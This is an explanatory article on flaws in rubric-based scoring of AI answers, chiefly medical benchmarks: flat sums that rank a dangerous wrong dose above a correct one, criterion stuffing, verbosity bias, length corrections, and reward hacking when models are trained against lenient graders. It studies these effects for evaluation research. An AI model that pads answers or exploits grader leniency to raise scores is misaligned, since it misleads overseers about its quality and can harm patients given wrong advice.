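To catch the nonsense essays, Cahill and colleagues trained a detector on e-rater's measurements. It correctly classified all 41,260 test essays as real or generated. Among 434,656 essays from actual examinations, it flagged 90, according to the paper's breakdown by task (the abstract gives 76, the number for a single task). Human markers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them unscorable, so the detector did almost no harm to honest candidates.

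Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run his program during an examination. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their essays, and he doubts that the detector would catch this. Cahill and colleagues say that essays with a little nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also cite an earlier ETS experiment that suggests small tricks bring little benefit. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5% is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The experiment doesn't show how much a coached student could gain with heavier padding.

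ETS found that e-rater scored essays from test takers in China higher than human raters did, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations on one of the two GRE tasks. One possible explanation, from ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes, is that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but only loosely on topic. Perelman suggests another cause, that e-rater misses many errors with "a" and "the". If either explanation is right, e-rater gave these candidates credit for something other than their ability to write a good answer.

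Partly because of such gaps, ETS chose to use e-rater cautiously in the GRE. A human rater scores each essay, and e-rater only checks that score (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). If the two scores differ by more than half a point, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. A candidate therefore gains nothing by inflating only the e-rater score. This method is expensive, because ETS expected 41% to 47% of essays to need more than one human score even with e-rater.

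By March 2020, ETS's website described a different rule, which Perelman quotes. When the human and e-rater scores closely agreed, the final score was their average. An essay scored 4 by the human rater and 4.5 by e-rater would then get 4.25 instead of 4, so a candidate could again gain a little from padding.

Human raters can also give too much weight to surface features. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) cites an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which people graded a piece of student writing once with a rubric and once without. Even with the rubric, the mechanics of the writing significantly influenced their marks, more than its content did.

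## How can an answer meet most criteria and still be wrong?

Under the flat sum, the correct short answer to the dosing question scores lower than the long answer that recommends double the right dose:

short answer (criteria 1, 3, 4 and 5): (2 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 20 = 12 / 20, or 60%

long answer (criteria 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8): (2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 20 = 13 / 20, or 65%

Both answers get the points for criteria 1 and 4, so the other six decide which scores higher. The long answer loses 7 points for its wrong clearance and wrong dose. The short answer loses 8 because it doesn't name the formula, suggest a repeat blood test, mention interactions or use headings. Doctors wouldn't trade the right dose for those four things, but together they carry more weight in the score. With any flat sum, a wrong answer beats a right one if the small credits that only the wrong answer earns add up to more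 than the large ones it misses.

Giving the dose more weight would put the two answers in the right order, but the long one would still look passable. If recommending 50 mg earned 6 points instead of 4, the short answer would score 14 / 22, or 64%, and the long one 13 / 22, or 59%. Even with a weight of 10, the highest that PRBench allows, the long answer would score 50%. Pushing it below 30% would take a weight of 28, almost two thirds of the new total, and the other seven criteria would then hardly matter.

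### What it costs to fail an essential criterion

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of this problem called failure score retention. It is the share of the score that an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion, meaning an essential one, and does everything else right. A rubric usually has several core criteria, so the measure takes the worst case, which is the core criterion that costs least to fail:

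failure score retention = 1 - (smallest weight of any core criterion) / (total weight)

The total counts negative weights as if they were positive. If the core of the dosing rubric is criteria 3, 4 and 5, the smallest core weight is 3 and the retention is 1 - 3/20, or 0.85. An answer that got only the dose wrong would keep 0.80. The long answer's wrong clearance led to a wrong dose, so it failed two core criteria and keeps 0.65. It met all the others, so no answer that fails those two can score higher.

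Aich and colleagues calculated the measure for 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The mean was 0.950, so in a typical rubric of this kind, an answer could fail something essential and still get about 95% of the points.

Human experts wrote these rubrics, but GPT-5.5 determined which criteria were essential. For each task, it simulated five relevant experts, such as an interventional cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care. A criterion belonged to the core if at least three of the five voted it essential.

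A rubric can have high retention even if its writers focused on what matters. The core criteria held 83.5% of the weight on average, compared with 50% in the dosing rubric, and retention was high mainly because there were so many of them. A rubric with 20 equally weighted, essential criteria has a retention of exactly 0.95. Splitting criteria into smaller parts reduces the penalty for each failure, even if the rubric contains no trivial items. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, warn against applying the rule of one aspect per criterion too literally. They recommend stopping at the smallest meaningful unit, because otherwise answers that are confidently wrong can get partial credit.

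Aich and colleagues also checked whether the weights matched the votes. For each rubric they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the criteria with more votes always have more weight and -1 if they always have less. They could do this for only 48 of the 60 rubrics, because in the other 12 every criterion got the same number of votes. The average correlation was 0.195, so the weights were only weakly related to the votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics the correlation was negative, so the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

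This finding shows only that human experts and GPT-5.5 disagreed about what was essential, not who was right. With only five votes per criterion, one or two changed votes could also turn a small positive correlation negative. A rubric can also pass this test and still rank answers wrongly. In the dosing rubric, for example, the three core criteria have the three largest weights, yet the answer with the wrong dose wins.

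### False statements that no criterion covers

The long answer loses points for its mistake under the dosing rubric, but mistakes that no criterion covers go unpenalized. Suppose the short answer had a fourth sentence telling the man to take four tablets at once if he misses a day. None of the eight criteria concerns missed doses, so the answer would still score 60%.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with medical rubrics. OpenAI's o3 answered medical questions, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then inserted one error into a copy of each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, invented studies and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Two other models first had to agree that a type of error suited the answer, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't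 have a wrong dose. The model that inserted the errors didn't have the rubric, so it couldn't deliberately choose errors the rubric would miss.

A program then checked that each edit was small. A wrong dose, for example, could replace no more than six tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. In an answer about a child with an ear infection, one edit changed the suggested painkillers from acetaminophen or ibuprofen to aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

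Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A model grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's rubric.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Grader | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
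|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | GPT-4.1 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The score stayed the same or rose in 69% of the pairs from HealthBench, 84% from LiveMedBench, which uses clinical cases from the internet, and 93% from HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians.

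An error sometimes raised the score, possibly because the grader isn't perfectly consistent. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench pairs again, 13% of them moved to a different column. Random changes should lower scores about as often as they raise them, so some of the falls are probably random too. If all the rises were random, the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs (31.1 - 11.2).

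Other graders did somewhat better. On another set of 2,039 altered HealthBench answers, the altered answer scored lower in 31% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 40% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% with GLM 5.2. But GLM 5.2 also scored the altered answer higher in 17% of pairs, compared with about 9% for each of the other two.

The errors that didn't lower the score were often serious. On HealthBench, the score fell in 73% of pairs in which the altered answer played down an emergency, but in only 20% of those with a wrong dose and 16% of those with a wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target. The clinical reviewers all agreed that every wrong dose and wrong threshold they saw could change the patient's care. They were less sure about four other types of error, including invented studies, which made up almost a quarter of the HealthBench pairs. Excluding all four types raises the share of pairs with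 a lower score, but only to about 34%.

### Why the rubrics missed them

Farrow and colleagues had three models judge, by majority vote, whether each HealthBench criterion written for a particular question concerned the content that had been changed in the answer. For 66% of the altered answers, no criterion did. This share was 24% for answers that played down an emergency, 72% for wrong doses, 88% for wrong thresholds and 95% for invented studies. A doctor who writes a rubric about chest pain can foresee that urgency will matter, but not which numbers or invented studies an answer will contain.

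A relevant criterion doesn't guarantee that the grader will catch the error either. One measure of how well a criterion separates the two versions is how often the original does better on it, with ties counting as half, so a useless criterion gets 0.5. Criteria unrelated to the error got 0.508, and relevant ones got only 0.609. This may be partly because a criterion could count as relevant without testing for the error. For a wrong dose, any criterion that referred to the drug was relevant, so one that only requires a mention of the drug would count, even though both versions pass it.

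In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested detailed rubrics, generated by the method behind RubricHub, on 490 pairs of correct and false answers from the MedHallu dataset. Specific facts were the subject of 79% of the criteria. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, the share of ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. This supports the explanation that a rubric catches a false statement mainly when a criterion contains the corresponding true statement.

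Rubric writers therefore face a tradeoff when choosing how many criteria to include. HealthBench Professional has about two per question, so failing one lowers the score a lot, but most errors fall outside both. HealthBench has about 11, which cover more of the answer, but failing one lowers the score less. Adding criteria didn't help much. HealthBench rubrics with more criteria left fewer scores unchanged, but the extra changes went in both directions. Among scores that changed, 88% went down when the rubric had at most 6 criteria, compared with 68% when it had 16 or more.

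The study used artificial errors, and nobody had checked that the original answers were error-free. The o3 answers were also long, and the rubrics tended to miss more errors in longer answers. The results therefore show how insensitive the scores are to an added error, but not how many high-scoring answers on these benchmarks are wrong.

Web searches could catch most of the errors. Farrow and colleagues used a system that looks up each claim to check 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores. It flagged the inserted error as unsupported in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and it is unclear how many of those claims were wrong.

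### Criteria without the right value

A criterion may also cover the right fact but accept any value for it. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents research the correct figures for a financial question before writing its rubric. The paper compares the system's rubrics with those of five other automatic methods, using expert rubrics as the standard. On one benchmark, rubrics from a method called Qworld covered 92% of what the experts asked for but stated the experts' expected value for only 24%.

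The missing values affected the scores. For each question, Lee and colleagues compared how each method's rubric and the expert rubric ranked eight models' answers. A score of 1 means the two rankings were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated. Qworld scored 0.42, the lowest of the six methods. FinAutoRubric stated the experts' value for 61% of their criteria and scored 0.62, the highest.

Rubrics that contain the values also catch more errors. In another test, Lee and colleagues made 50 altered versions of answers to financial questions, each with the wrong period, scope or assumption, and recalculated the figures to match. The score fell for 41 of the 50. That is far better than the medical rubrics did, but most of these questions have a single numerical result, which the alterations often changed. An error in a side remark would be harder to catch.

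A value stated in a rubric may be wrong. One question in this test involved a hypothetical increase in the number of new stores that the restaurant chain Chipotle opens. The FinAutoRubric rubric applied the increase to all the stores open at the end of the year. An answer altered to make the same mistake scored 55 out of 100, while the original answer scored zero. Lee and colleagues report that human experts make such errors too, with one appearing in three of the 45 expert rubrics in their review.

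### Is this just partial credit?

One could reply that a rubric should give partial credit. FinAutoRubric generated a rubric for a question about what share of the restaurant company Texas Roadhouse's capital spending went to one of its brands over five quarters. The first draft gave all 100 points to the final figure, 11.8%. A reviewing model identified a flaw in this draft, which was that an answer with the right method and one arithmetic error would score zero, the same as an answer that got nothing right. The final version gives 60 points for the figure and 40 for the work behind it.

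Three financial analysts compared expert rubrics with FinAutoRubric's for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and disagreed about how much credit a partly correct answer should get. One noticed that an answer to one question could earn 12.4 out of 100 points under FinAutoRubric's rubric by retrieving only the base revenues, the starting figures for the calculation, but would earn none under the expert rubric. The same analyst also objected to an expert rubric that gave half its points to an answer that stopped halfway and was of no use to the person asking. Another analyst wanted credit for every step, so that "one error doesn't wipe out the rest of the answer."

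The answer that gives only the base revenues may contain no errors, and a reader can see that the calculation is missing and continue from there. The long answer to the dosing question is wrong, but because it is complete, a reader gets no similar warning.

A flat sum can even score a wrong answer above an incomplete one. Suppose the long answer had told the man to ask a pharmacist instead of choosing a dose. It would meet criteria 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 and score 10/20, or 50%. Recommending 100 mg adds three points under criterion 4, because that dose matches the answer's miscalculated clearance. Neither version earns points under criterion 5. The rubric therefore scores the dangerous dose 15 percentage points higher than the advice to ask a pharmacist.

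Whether partial credit is reasonable also depends on what people use the score for. Rewarding steps separately makes sense for a developer who wants to know what a model can do. The verdicts on the long answer show that the model got the formula and the dose bands right but used the wrong creatinine value. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model's advice needs to know how often the dose is right, which an average score doesn't measure. A model that answers 65% of questions perfectly and leaves the rest blank has the same 65% average as a model that answers every question the way the long answer does.

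Mehta and colleagues use one score to compare models and another to train them. Their benchmark, ComplexConstraints, tests whether models can follow complicated instructions, with 10 to 40 criteria per task. To compare models, they count only the tasks on which an answer meets every criterion. In June 2026, the best of the 18 models on their public leaderboard did so on 40.4% of the tasks. For training, they score each criterion separately, because an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria should earn more than one that meets 15.

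If an answer has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 equally weighted criteria, its expected score under a simple sum is 95%, but its chance of meeting all 20 is about 36% (0.95^20).

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion works only if every criterion is essential. Under that rule, both answers to the dosing question would fail, the short one partly because it has no headings. To tell them apart, the scoring rule has to treat the core criteria differently from the rest, for instance by capping the score when the dose is wrong. The short answer meets all three core criteria, while the long answer meets only the one for consistency, because it is consistent with its own mistake.

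## How much does a longer answer gain by covering more criteria?

The long answer to the dosing question outscores the correct one only because of its extra content, which doesn't make the recommended dose any safer. Adding content that meets more criteria without making the answer better is called criterion stuffing. It doesn't require seeing the rubric or intending to cheat, because under a flat sum a habit of writing more is enough to produce it.

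Consider what one more sentence does to the score. It may meet a criterion that the answer hadn't met yet, which adds that criterion's weight. More often it meets none, and the score stays the same because a flat sum doesn't charge for useless text. It may also contain a fault, but as Farrow and colleagues found with medical answers, the rubric often has no criterion that covers it. For one extra sentence,

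expected gain = (chance of meeting a new criterion x its weight - chance of triggering a penalty x its weight) / total positive weight

When most criteria reward presence, the second product is usually much smaller than the first, so the expected score rises with length.

Each added sentence gains less as fewer criteria remain unmet. In an invented example, an answer has earned 60 of 100 points, and each further sentence has a 5% chance of meeting any given remaining criterion. Ignoring penalties, the expected score after n extra sentences is 100 - 40 x 0.95^n. Ten sentences raise it from 60 to 76, the next ten to 86, and twenty more to 95. The score rises by the same amount whether or not any of those sentences are useful to the reader.

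### Graders that prefer long answers

Model graders may also favour long text for its own sake, a tendency known as verbosity bias. This is separate from criterion stuffing, which works even if the grader makes no mistakes, since the long answer to the dosing question does mention interactions. A biased grader might pass a thorough-looking answer on a criterion it doesn't meet, and this bias could occur with any rubric, or with none.

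Verbosity bias and stuffing also need different remedies, because a better grader would reduce only the first. Experiments that compare longer and shorter answers measure both effects together. One could separate them by adding a paragraph unrelated to any criterion, such as a history of the hospital. If the score rose, the increase would come from verbosity bias.

### Asking for longer answers

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark. The researchers gave two models 406 cases with three different instructions, for a concise but complete interpretation, an interpretation, and a detailed interpretation. The median answer grew from about 500 characters under the concise instruction to 1,900 under the detailed one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about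 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max.

Scores rose with length for both models. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model on each of two sets of cases, and the slopes ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points (out of 100) per 1,000 characters, with an average of 5.8. Each line was fitted to only three averages, one per instruction. The benchmark also sets an item's score to zero if the answer makes any error on a safety-critical list, so an extra sentence can lower the score much more than it would if points were simply added up. Longer answers still scored higher, probably because models seldom made those errors.

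Zhao and colleagues point out that the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length. A model asked for detail may consider another diagnosis or calculate an extra value, which can improve the answer. The slope therefore shows the typical gain from a longer answer, which is larger than the gain from padding. It also doesn't carry over directly to English, because a Chinese character usually conveys more than an English letter.

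### The HealthBench length correction

OpenAI introduced a correction for length with HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score - c x (characters - 2,000)

Here the score runs from 0 to 1, and c is the penalty per character. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. According to Zhao and colleagues, who drew on the method for their own benchmark, OpenAI estimated how score depends on length by comparing answers produced at different levels of verbosity.

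OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a separate penalty for each version of the test:

| Test | c | Points lost per 500 extra characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 1.47 |
| HealthBench | 0.0000598 | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.0000040 | 0.20 |

If these penalties match the measured gain from length, 1,000 extra characters typically add about 3 points on HealthBench Professional, 6 on HealthBench and 8 on HealthBench Hard. The tiny penalty for HealthBench Consensus makes sense because OpenAI's recent models already score between 94 and 97 on it, so a longer answer can add little.

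OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer may be better if the additional information is valuable. It corrects for length because long answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and because developers could use length to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. The prompts don't mention the penalty.

The system card reports eight OpenAI models both ways. These are four of them on the original HealthBench:

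| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of all eight models and the lowest length-adjusted score. On HealthBench Hard, the unadjusted score fell from 41.6 for GPT-5 to 31.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the adjusted score fell only from 34.7 to 33.1. Most of the apparent decline therefore comes from the newer model's shorter answers.

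The correction does not change the order of the eight models on HealthBench Professional. Seven write answers of similar length, between about 3,200 and 3,800 characters, and GPT-5.1, which writes much more, comes last either way. GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 by 6.9 points before the correction and 8.7 after it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are also shorter, its lead is better evidence of real progress than a higher score from a model that writes more.

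### Rankings that reverse

Answers from different companies' models can differ more in length. In November 2026, the developers of a new medical model published both kinds of score for it, the Gemma 4 model they built it from, and two leading commercial models. All four answered without extended reasoning, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers.

| Model | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted |
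|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 38.29 | 31.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| New medical model | 50.20 | 43.10 | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.92 | 34.17 | 22.95 | 18.50 |

On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.58 points before the length correction and trails by 1.32 after it. The correction subtracts 0.00294 points for each character beyond the first 2,000. Claude Opus 5 lost 10.18 points, which corresponds to about 3,460 extra characters, or an average answer of 5,460. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.28 points, which corresponds to an average answer of about 3,120 characters. Claude Opus 5's answers were therefore roughly 2,350 characters longer, which made its penalty 6.9 points larger, more than its original lead.

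This reversal depends on the exact value of c. The two models would tie if c were about 0.0000238, so a penalty one fifth smaller would put Claude Opus 5 slightly ahead. An error of that size is plausible because a single value of c won't suit every model. In the Med Evidence Bench experiment, each extra character raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score almost twice as much as Qwen3.8-Max's on the same cases. The length-adjusted scores suggest that Claude Opus 5 and the model it is compared with here are close, but they don't establish which is better.

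The reversal on HealthBench Hard depends much less on the exact size of the length penalty. The new medical model has the highest unadjusted score of the four, 3.28 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its adjusted score is almost 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A penalty one fifth as large would still put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

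Zhao and colleagues applied a similar correction to ten models, using the median length of the models' ordinary answers as the neutral point instead of a fixed 2,000 characters. The ranking didn't change on cases built from real laboratory reports. On shorter cases that state the clinical question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to fourth and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. Before the correction, they had scored 45.3 and 44.2, with answers averaging about 2,180 and 930 characters. Baichuan-M4 kept first place with a lead of 20 points. A correction for length mostly matters when two models have similar scores but very different answer lengths.

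### When short answers leave out too much

A test that penalizes length may also push developers to cut information a doctor needs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system that passes each question through several specialised steps built on Google's Gemini models. On the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional, its answers below 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, the lowest of any length group, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. They attribute the low scores to missing "anchors", the specific facts a rubric requires, such as a dose or the threshold for a treatment.

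These figures compare answers to different questions, so they don't show that lengthening a short answer would have raised its score. A system may write little because it refused, or because it lacked useful information about the case. A missing anchor also lowers the score whether or not a patient would have needed it, so the figures don't distinguish needed content from content added only to meet more criteria.

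Cruz and Rey-Blanco also capped the answers at 3,000 characters and told the system to cut filler but never drug names, doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score given by GPT-5.4 rose from 61.7 to 62.7. They attribute the rise mainly to the smaller length penalty. Because slightly fewer answers scored zero, they conclude that the cap didn't remove any anchors.

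The shorter answers seem to have lost some rubric credit. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the shorter answers must have earned about 3.6 fewer points from the rubric itself. The number of zeros doesn't contradict this, since an answer can miss a few more criteria without losing all its points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same two versions, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the graders disagree about length, but both results are also consistent with a loss of rubric credit that the smaller penalty outweighed only when GPT-5.4 graded. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the lost content mattered to patients or only met optional criteria.

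Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the correction treats references, caveats and patient-specific contraindications as padding. They want clinicians to check how quality varies with length, and would exempt references and supplementary material that make an answer easier to verify. They have an interest in this because their own system tended to write long answers, but the formula does penalize added length equally, whether it contains a contraindication or a pleasantry.

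### What a straight-line correction can do

The correction works best for comparing models that write different amounts. It subtracts roughly what an average model gains by writing more, so extra text helps a model only if it earns points at a higher rate than usual. Because c comes from actual scores, the correction also removes some of the effect of a grader's preference for long answers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from that preference.

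It doesn't stop stuffing from paying. In the invented example above, suppose the answer starts at 2,000 characters and each extra sentence has 100. The expected scores are then:

| Extra sentences | No correction | Professional penalty | Hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| 20 | 85.7 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 94.9 | 83.1 | 63.5 |
| 80 | 99.3 | 75.8 | 36.6 |

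The score peaks after about 37 added sentences under the Professional penalty and about 18 under the Hard penalty. The penalty grows at a constant rate while each added sentence gains less, so adding more text eventually lowers the score. The length at which this happens depends on how many criteria remain unmet and how easily a sentence can meet one. A developer who uses the score to train a model has an incentive to let answers grow to that length.

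The correction also favours answers that mention many criteria in few words. Suppose the short answer to the dosing question has 200 characters and the long one 3,000. With the Professional penalty, the short answer goes from 60 to 65.3 and the long one from 65 to 62.1, so the correct answer now scores higher. But if the writer of the long answer cut it to 1,000 characters and kept every mention, it would score 67.9 and be ahead again, while still recommending twice the right dose. A phrase such as "check for drug interactions" earns 10 points, and its length of about 30 characters lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point.

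The formula also gives credit for saying very little. Applied literally, it would add 15.7 points to an empty answer on HealthBench Hard, not far below Gemma 4 31B's adjusted score of 18.5. A floor or a minimum length would prevent this, but an answer that omits an important warning could still regain some of the lost points by being short.

This happens because the formula counts characters regardless of content. If two answers to the same question each grow by 500 characters, HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points from both, even if one adds a warning about a dangerous drug combination that the rubric writer didn't think of and the other repeats its introduction. Only a grader that judges the added statements themselves, as precision measures require, could score the two differently.

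## What happens when a model is trained to score well on such a rubric?

Developers usually train models on rubrics by reinforcement learning, which proceeds in rounds. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, typically 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric.
2. A grader checks each answer against the rubric, and the flat sum of its verdicts becomes the reward.
3. A program compares each reward with the average for that question.
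4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like those above the average and less likely to write answers like those below it.

After a few hundred rounds on different questions, training ends. The studies in this section mostly use a version called GRPO, which works out how far to push each answer up or down with this formula:

advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

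Suppose a model answers the dosing question four times. The average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.079.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer, recommends 100 mg | 0.65 | +1.26 |
| Short answer, recommends 50 mg | 0.60 | +0.63 |
| Long answer, refers the man to a pharmacist | 0.50 | -0.63 |
| Long answer, recommends 100 mg, no headings or interactions | 0.45 | -1.26 |

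The adjustment favours the dangerous answer twice as strongly as the correct one. The first and last answers recommend the same wrong dose and differ only in the headings and the mention of interactions, so this round teaches the model to add both. These habits earn rewards on other questions too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that general criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many rubrics, so an easy way to satisfy one earns rewards on all of those questions.

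Reward hacking occurs when a model's reward rises while its work moves away from what the reward was meant to measure. The experiments below use fairly small models, but rubric training is not limited to small models. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports suggest that they were trained with rubric-like criteria, though developers often only partly document this.

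### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

A reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a training experiment to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. The rubrics came from RubricHub, where presence-based criteria account for about 90% of the weight.

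In each field, the model was trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else unchanged. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. If the training grader's scores rise and these reference graders' scores don't, the training grader is the cause, because the rubrics and answers are identical.

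Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference graders rejected. If the newly credited criteria were worth 20 points and all three reference graders rejected criteria worth 8 of those points, the share would be 40%.

| Field | Training grader | Agreement with reference graders before training | New credits rejected |
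|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15-21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19-28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new things the model seemed to have learned to do were missing from its answers, according to the reference graders. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in that setting. They wrote better answers overall, but the weak grader was no safer to train them against.

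The share would probably rise somewhat even if the model didn't learn to exploit the grader. Once real improvement slows, more of the new credits come from chance differences between answers, and a lenient grader will often be wrong about those. But chance doesn't explain why the weak grader's score kept rising after the reference score had levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450.

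Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a run without their proposed remedy. A stronger grader's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising.

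It is less clear how many of the strong grader's credits were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a measure of agreement that runs up to 100 and weights passes and fails equally, the three reference graders scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Even the reference graders' unanimous rejections matched the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts did. The reference graders may therefore often have been wrong when they rejected the strong grader's credits. But the answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well any of the graders judge answers from a model trained on rubrics.

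### How graders give too much credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that all three reference graders rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented to fit the dosing question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
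|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises a repeat blood test and says when" | Advises the test but gives no date |
| Counts implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Explains that the dose is lower because the drug builds up" | Lowers the dose without giving a reason |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "States that kidney function declines with age" | Mentions the man's age and his kidneys |

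In each case, the grader accepts something that resembles the required content, so even a well-written criterion can reward a surface feature if the grader reads it loosely. In about a sixth of all cases (second row), the answer made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. If the criterion is "correctly concludes Y because of X", for example, the grader gives credit for Y alone.

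The largest group of errors was giving credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, although the grading instructions required them to meet every part. Splitting compound criteria would prevent many of these errors, but it can also remove the link between a conclusion and its reason. Following the guide in *Chasing the Tail* would do this to the dosing criterion.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Training seems to have produced more of the same kinds of errors rather than new ones. The sample contains only cases where the grader was too generous, so it doesn't show how often graders wrongly withhold credit.

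### A warning sign inside the model

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. Then they measured the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

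With the weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it only measures how close the model is to writing for the rubric, not whether the rubric is any good.

In the same check, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the reference graders when the medical rubric was in its instructions, about twice the best score from training with the weak grader. Some of this gap is because criteria such as "recommends 50 mg" give away the answer. But it also suggests that many of the points an ordinary answer misses are for things the model could easily have written if it had known they were wanted. If so, training on the rubric partly teaches the model to guess what rubrics usually contain.

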